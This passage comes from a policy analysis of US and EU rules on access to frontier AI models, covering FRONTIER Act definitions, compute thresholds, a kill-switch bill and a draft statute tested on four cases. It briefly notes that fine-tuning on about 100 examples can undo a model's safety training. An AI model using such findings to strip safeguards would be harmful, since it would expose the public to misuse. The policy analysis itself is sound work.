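Any of these powers could also be abused. Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) says that in August he and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about what they considered the administration's unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging models. A law that requires written findings and a hearing would address part of that complaint. But section 8 allows a model to be restricted for chosen categories of people, and a secretary could use that power to favour some customers over others. For up to 45 days, a court could review the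 order only for constitutional violations. Congress could shorten that period to a week or two for orders that single out particular groups.

Political influence can also weaken enforcement. Under the FRONTIER text, state attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for the ordinary fines, but a state's case would stop if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. It would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file its own lawsuit, settle for a small sum, and leave the state unable to continue its case.

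### Once the weights are public

None of these sanctions can bring back a model that people have downloaded. A fine of $1.5 billion would discourage future developers only if they could pay it and did business in Europe.

A section 8 order covers altered versions of a model and later models trained on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. That last group might include a website that kept distributing the model after learning of the order, but not a stranger who downloaded the model and runs it on rented computers.

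Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, raises the same difficulty. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Developers can't control copies on other people's machines in this way, so unless the bill exempts open-weight models, it might in effect prohibit them.

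For open weights, a stop order helps only if the developer receives it before uploading the file, so officials need to know about the upload in advance. But the FRONTIER text lets a developer publish its report on the day of release. The two bills would work better together than either would alone, because officials would have both Warner's 21 days' notice and the power under section 8 to act on it.

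## A draft access duty, tested on four cases

A law on access to AI models must first define which models and companies it covers. Most frontier AI laws start with the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. American laws usually add a test of the developer's size, so that the heavier duties fall only on big companies.

| Law or bill | Training operations | Company size for the main duties | Can officials add a model below the threshold? |
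|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI, within three years | No |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Yes |

The two American size tests cover different companies. A start-up that has raised and spent $1 billion but sold very little could be exempt from California's framework duty and still have to write a framework under FRONTIER. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

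CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it doesn't pose a systemic risk.

### What training compute misses

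Training compute is a convenient test because a developer knows the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the developer's computing bills. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the link between compute and capability changes as training methods become more efficient.

Suppose a dangerous hacking ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to produce today, and better methods halve that number every year. In two years it would take 7.5 × 10^25 operations, under the American threshold. In five years it would take about 9 × 10^24, under the European one too. A developer can fall below the thresholds sooner by training a small model on a large one's answers, because the operations that produced the large model don't count towards the small one's total.

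The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary for AI Security to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise it. The Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to cover a dangerous model just below that threshold.

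The law could instead cover any model that performs well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. This would include the small hacking model and leave out a huge model that is only good at translation. But nobody would know whether the law applied to a model until somebody tested it. A careless developer could avoid the law by never testing, and a poor result doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. It would also be wasteful to make every university that trains a small model test whether it can help with bioweapons.

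*MAIAM* suggests using compute to set the lowest tier a model can be placed in, and tests of dangerous abilities to decide where the frontier tier begins. A statute could similarly use a low compute threshold to decide which companies must test their models, and the results to decide which companies have further duties. Some dangerous models would still fall below the compute threshold. Officials could test the popular ones themselves, but this would often be too late for a model that can be downloaded.

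### What triggers a duty under FRONTIER

The law must also specify what triggers a covered developer's duties. Under the July text, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing a new or substantially modified model to even one paying customer therefore triggers the bill's required report.

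The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include offering a new fine-tuning service and releasing the model's weights, neither of which requires retraining the model.

This definition is circular, though. If a developer decides that its new fine-tuning service needs no assessment, it has also decided that the service isn't a substantial modification, so it has nothing to report. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria that might settle such cases. The developer would also have to explain how it identifies a substantial modification, but it would do so in a framework it writes itself.

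The bill's examples also concern what users can do with a model, not who the users are. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200, the model and the style of access could have stayed the same. A government lawyer could argue that quadrupling the number of users is a significant change in deployment, and the developer could answer that adding customers is not. An access duty should explicitly define opening a model to a new group as a significant change.

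### Internal use, resellers, hosts and foreign developers

Under the July text, a company that runs a model only for its own staff hasn't deployed it and doesn't have to publish a report. A large developer would still have to cover internal use in its framework and send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months. These summaries might reveal a pattern of careless containment, but they are far too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

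The definition of deployment also excludes giving a model to an outsider for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. This sensibly avoids treating an auditor as a customer, but a developer could call a preview for 500 companies an evaluation because they all send in bug reports.

The bill mostly leaves out resellers and cloud companies, because a "frontier developer" must have trained a frontier model or started training one. A cloud company that downloads somebody else's weights and sells access to them has done neither. According to CSIS, California's and New York's laws also put duties only on developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

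A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is a harder case. FRONTIER counts the computing used in the original training run along with any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that spends $300 adapting a frontier model has arguably produced a frontier model itself. It would then have to publish a report or risk daily fines. A court might reject this reading, but the start-up would have to pay for legal advice on whether the duty applied. The European Commission's guidelines avoid most of the problem by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

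FRONTIER applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which seems broad enough to cover a Chinese developer whose weights Americans can download. It would also require large developers to register, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a public registry of those that have registered. But a company with no American staff, customers or bank account could ignore the $10,000 daily fine for not registering. The EU requires foreign developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, which at least gives officials a contact. In practice, the websites and cloud companies that distribute a foreign model are much easier to regulate than its developer.

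### An illustrative statute

The clauses below are the author's illustration and don't come from any bill. "The Agency" is whichever body the legislature chooses. A real statute would also need provisions on audits and penalties.

> *Coverage.* A "covered model" is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that reaches the danger level in the Agency's standard tests. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^25 operations must run those tests before offering access to it, and the Agency may run them on any model. A "provider" is anyone who offers access to a covered model, whether or not they trained it. To "offer access" is to let any person, including the provider's own staff, query, inspect, fine-tune or copy the model. A company that only stores models or rents out computers becomes a provider when the Agency notifies it that a covered model is on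 its systems.

The clause combines the American threshold with the EU's lower one and the EU's power to designate models. It is written to cover small models with dangerous abilities and resellers that didn't train the models they sell. The rule for hosts resembles US copyright law, under which a website that stores its users' files can generally avoid liability for infringing ones by removing them promptly once it knows about them. Without such a rule, a site holding millions of models would have to check every one.

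> *Assessment.* Before offering a new kind of access, or opening an existing kind to a new group, a provider must assess in writing what those users could do with the least restricted version they will get. If the provider cannot withdraw the access, it must assume that users will remove the safeguards, and must send the assessment to the Agency 21 days before the access begins. For internal tests, the assessment need only cover whether the model could reach outside systems. A provider may rely on another provider's assessment if it offers only the access that assessment covered.

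Kembery and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want evaluators to measure how each style of access affects a model's performance on harmful tasks and its resistance to jailbreaks, and to compare expert users with novices. The nearest legal equivalent is FRONTIER's report on substantial modifications. The 21 days come from Senator Warner's bill. The clause guards against a developer testing its chat window and then offering a much more powerful form of access. It also gives officials some warning before an irreversible release, although they would need a separate power to stop it.

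The last sentence is for ordinary businesses. A shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on a covered model is technically a provider, but it can rely on the developer's assessment as long as it uses the model as the developer intended.

> *High-risk access.* If the assessment or the Agency's tests show that a kind of access would substantially help users carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, the provider must verify the identity of each user and of the people who control any organisation that applies. It must log which account used which version of the model and when. It must suspend an account when it learns of serious misuse.

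This clause is based on the identification rule for US banks and includes a check on who controls an organisation, because shell companies are easy to get. It guards against a developer that publishes a careful framework and then sells a dangerous model to anyone with a credit card. It leaves fast-changing details, such as login methods, to an official code.

> *Reasonable care.* A provider must take reasonable care in deciding who gets access and on what conditions. If it departs from the Agency's code of practice, it must prove that its own method works at least as well. If the provider follows the code, the Agency must prove that the provider knew the code's method had stopped working.

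Britain's workplace safety law reverses the burden of proof in a similar way, and the EU AI Act comes close to doing so for companies that don't sign its code. The clause guards against companies setting their own standard, and against a developer using an official method as a defence when it knows fraudsters have beaten that method.

> *Refusals.* A provider must publish its criteria for high-risk access, except its fraud-detection methods. It must tell each refused applicant the main reason for the refusal within 14 days. The applicant may ask an independent reviewer to check whether the provider applied its criteria honestly and consistently. The reviewer may order a new decision but may not grant access. A provider that withdraws access must give 30 days' notice unless it suspects misuse or the law requires it to act sooner.

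US lenders already have a similar duty. Federal credit law generally gives them 30 days to tell a rejected applicant of the decision, and the applicant is entitled to specific reasons. The EU's rules on researchers' access to platform data go further by having a regulator decide who qualifies. The draft clause guards against a developer refusing everyone it has doubts about or turning away a competitor in the name of safety. The notice period responds to a neglected suggestion from Kembery and colleagues that governments consider how to help people who lose access they depend on.

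> *Records.* A provider must keep its assessments, approvals, refusals and withdrawals for five years, with the reasons written at the time. It must keep its usage logs for one year but may delete the text of users' requests after 30 days. It may have a judge review a demand for records before it faces any penalty.

The five-year period comes from the bank rule. FRONTIER would similarly require a developer to keep its yearly audit reports for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Without the clause, an auditor who comes once a year might find only the last month's records. Review by a judge reduces the risk that a court will strike down the clause, as one did with Los Angeles's rule on hotel registers.

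> *Review.* The Agency must review the thresholds, the tests and the code every year, and may raise or lower the thresholds. The clause on high-risk access expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The Commission can already change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. FRONTIER would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to increase them. The draft's expiry date guards against keeping identity checks that cost a lot and stop little misuse. It is also the riskiest part of the draft, because a useful duty could lapse if the legislature deadlocks.

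### A consultancy that resells its access

A developer verifies a 60-person security consultancy and gives it access to a hosted hacking model. Two months later, the consultancy sets up a website that forwards strangers' requests to the model for $500 a month.

The case against the consultancy is that it lets people query a covered model, which makes it a provider, and it hasn't checked who they are. To prove this, the Agency would only need to show how the website works and produce some of its records. The consultancy couldn't rely on the developer's assessment, because that covered 60 professionals and not the general public. FRONTIER wouldn't apply to the consultancy, since it has never trained a model.

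The developer is in a much stronger position because it did the required checks. The Agency would have to show that the developer departed from the code, for example by not investigating a sudden jump in use, or that it learned of serious misuse and left the account open. The developer could answer that its contract banned resale and that 60 testers working for different clients produce heavy, irregular traffic anyway. Logs showing requests from 30 countries at all hours would weaken that answer.

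The draft doesn't settle when a developer "learns" of misuse. Suppose its software flags the account on May 10 and no employee reads the alert until June 2. The Agency would argue that the developer learned of the misuse on May 10, and the developer would argue for June 2. Counting every automatic alert as knowledge would make developers suspend innocent customers, but counting only the alerts employees have read would encourage developers to leave them unread. The code could set a deadline for reading alerts, perhaps two days for high-risk accounts.

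The line between ordinary consulting and resale is also unclear. A consultant who uses the model to write a report on a client's network is just using it, while the website is clearly offering access. But a consultant might also type in whatever a client emails and send back the answer unchanged, which in effect lets the client query the model without anyone checking who the client is. A court would probably treat this as offering access if it happened routinely, but the draft's wording doesn't guarantee that.

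### Fine-tuning without a new assessment

In January a developer assesses its model for use through a chat window and finds no serious danger. In June it lets 3,000 business customers fine-tune the model without assessing it again.

This is the easiest breach to prove. Fine-tuning is a different kind of access from asking a model questions, so the Agency only has to show that the service opened in June and that the developer has no written assessment of it from before then. It doesn't have to prove that any customer misused the service. Under FRONTIER, the Agency might first have to argue that the change "necessitated" an assessment.

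The developer could reply that the January assessment covered fine-tuning. That would be a good defence if the developer had tested fine-tuned versions, but not if the assessment only mentioned them. The developer could also argue that the new service is too limited to count, because customers can upload only 100 examples to adjust the model's tone. But in research cited in *MAIAM*, roughly 100 examples were enough to undo safety training in models with open weights. In other experiments, just a few hostile examples weakened safeguards. The risk may be lower for a hosted service, which can screen what customers upload, but the developer would need to test it to know.

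The draft is less helpful when access expands gradually. It isn't obvious whether a developer provides a new kind of access, or more of the same kind, when it later raises the limit from 100 examples to 10,000, lets the model browse the web, or lets it run for a day without supervision. The code could list changes that always require a new assessment, and the developer would have to justify skipping an assessment.

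The clause also shares a weakness with the framework laws, because a developer could meet the deadline with a one-page assessment. The Agency would then have to rely on the duty of reasonable care. If the code described the tests a proper assessment should include, the developer would have to prove that its assessment was as good.

### A qualified researcher who is refused

A researcher at a university in Kenya wants to study whether a hacking model's safeguards work in Swahili. She has published in the field, her university confirms her identity, and she appears to meet every published criterion. The developer replies that her application "does not meet our requirements".

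The developer has already broken the law, because the explanation in its email doesn't count as a reason. The Agency needs no other evidence. But if the developer only has to send a better explanation, the researcher still has no access, so the review matters more to her.

The reviewer would compare her file with those of applicants the developer accepted. If the developer had admitted five American researchers with weaker qualifications, it would have to explain the difference. It might say that it can't verify Kenyan documents as reliably, or that somebody could force her to hand over her login. Either could be a legitimate concern. The reasons the developer recorded in June would help the reviewer judge whether it had this concern then or thought of it after she complained.

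Suppose, though, that one of the developer's published criteria is "based in a country where we have an office". The developer has applied it honestly to everyone, so the researcher loses, even though the criterion has little to do with safety and excludes most of Africa. The reviewer can check whether the developer followed its criteria but can't throw out a bad one. The Agency could argue that reasonable care includes not excluding people needlessly, but the developer would answer that a duty of care is about preventing harm. The code could forbid particular criteria if the legislature gave it that power.

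The draft also doesn't help when there are too few places. If 200 qualified researchers apply for 50 subsidised accounts, the developer has to refuse 150, and "we chose others" may be the true reason. A lottery would be fair but might leave out the most useful project.

Letting the reviewer grant access, as European regulators can in effect do for platform data, would protect researchers better. However, a mistake about a hacking model could do more damage than a mistake about social media data, and the reviewer would need security expertise that is hard to find. Ordering the developer to decide again is a compromise, but a stubborn developer could refuse the same researcher again with a more carefully written reason.

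### A company that publishes weights

A developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to publish the weights. It assesses the model and finds that it would substantially help with serious cyberattacks once somebody removes the safeguards. The developer sends the assessment to the Agency and uploads the weights 22 days later.

Because the developer gave proper notice, the Agency would have to rely on the clause on high-risk access, which requires a provider to verify every user's identity. People can download a file from a public website without proving who they are, so the Agency could argue that the developer broke the law with the first download. If the developer had skipped the notice, the Agency could prove a breach by showing that it had received none, though the weights would already be public.

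The developer has a good reply. The assessment clause expressly allows for access that a provider can't withdraw, so the legislature must have expected some developers to publish weights. Nobody can keep usage logs for a model running on a stranger's computer, and a duty that is impossible to perform probably wasn't meant to apply. Judges also tend to avoid readings that make a law constitutionally doubtful, and reading this one as a hidden ban on publication would raise a serious First Amendment problem.

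Both readings are plausible, which is a bad result for the decision that matters most. The draft either bans the publication of dangerous weights without saying so or allows it with nothing more than 21 days' notice. A developer couldn't tell which, and a court might answer years after people had copied the file. The clause should therefore be revised to add this paragraph:

> *Published weights.* The duties to verify users, keep logs and suspend accounts do not apply to weights that anyone may download. Instead, a provider must not publish the weights of a covered model if, without its safeguards, the model would help with a serious cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon substantially more than any model on the Agency's list of models already available for download. The Agency must update the list each January. If the Agency believes a planned release would break this rule, it may,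 within 21 days of receiving the assessment, ask a judge to stop the release.

The revision makes the dispute a factual one about how much the model adds to what people can already download. The Agency would have to prove its case with test results, and the developer could answer with its own. The rule sets narrow criteria, leaves the decision to a judge, and gives the Agency a deadline, so it avoids some of the features that the judges in *Bernstein* objected to. But it still restricts publishing, and a court could strike it down.

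Updating the list only once a year stops a group of developers from raising the limit a little every week by citing one another's releases. It also helps with websites that store a foreign developer's weights. Once the Agency notifies a site that it carries a covered model, the site can't argue, at least until January, that the model is harmless because people can already download it. The Agency still can't reach copies that people have saved, and it may not be able to reach the developer.

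But the Agency would eventually have to add that foreign model to the list, and American developers could then publish models just as dangerous. That is reasonable, since stopping them would no longer prevent much harm. In the long run, then, the rule can be only as strict as the rules in the most permissive country whose developers can build such a model.
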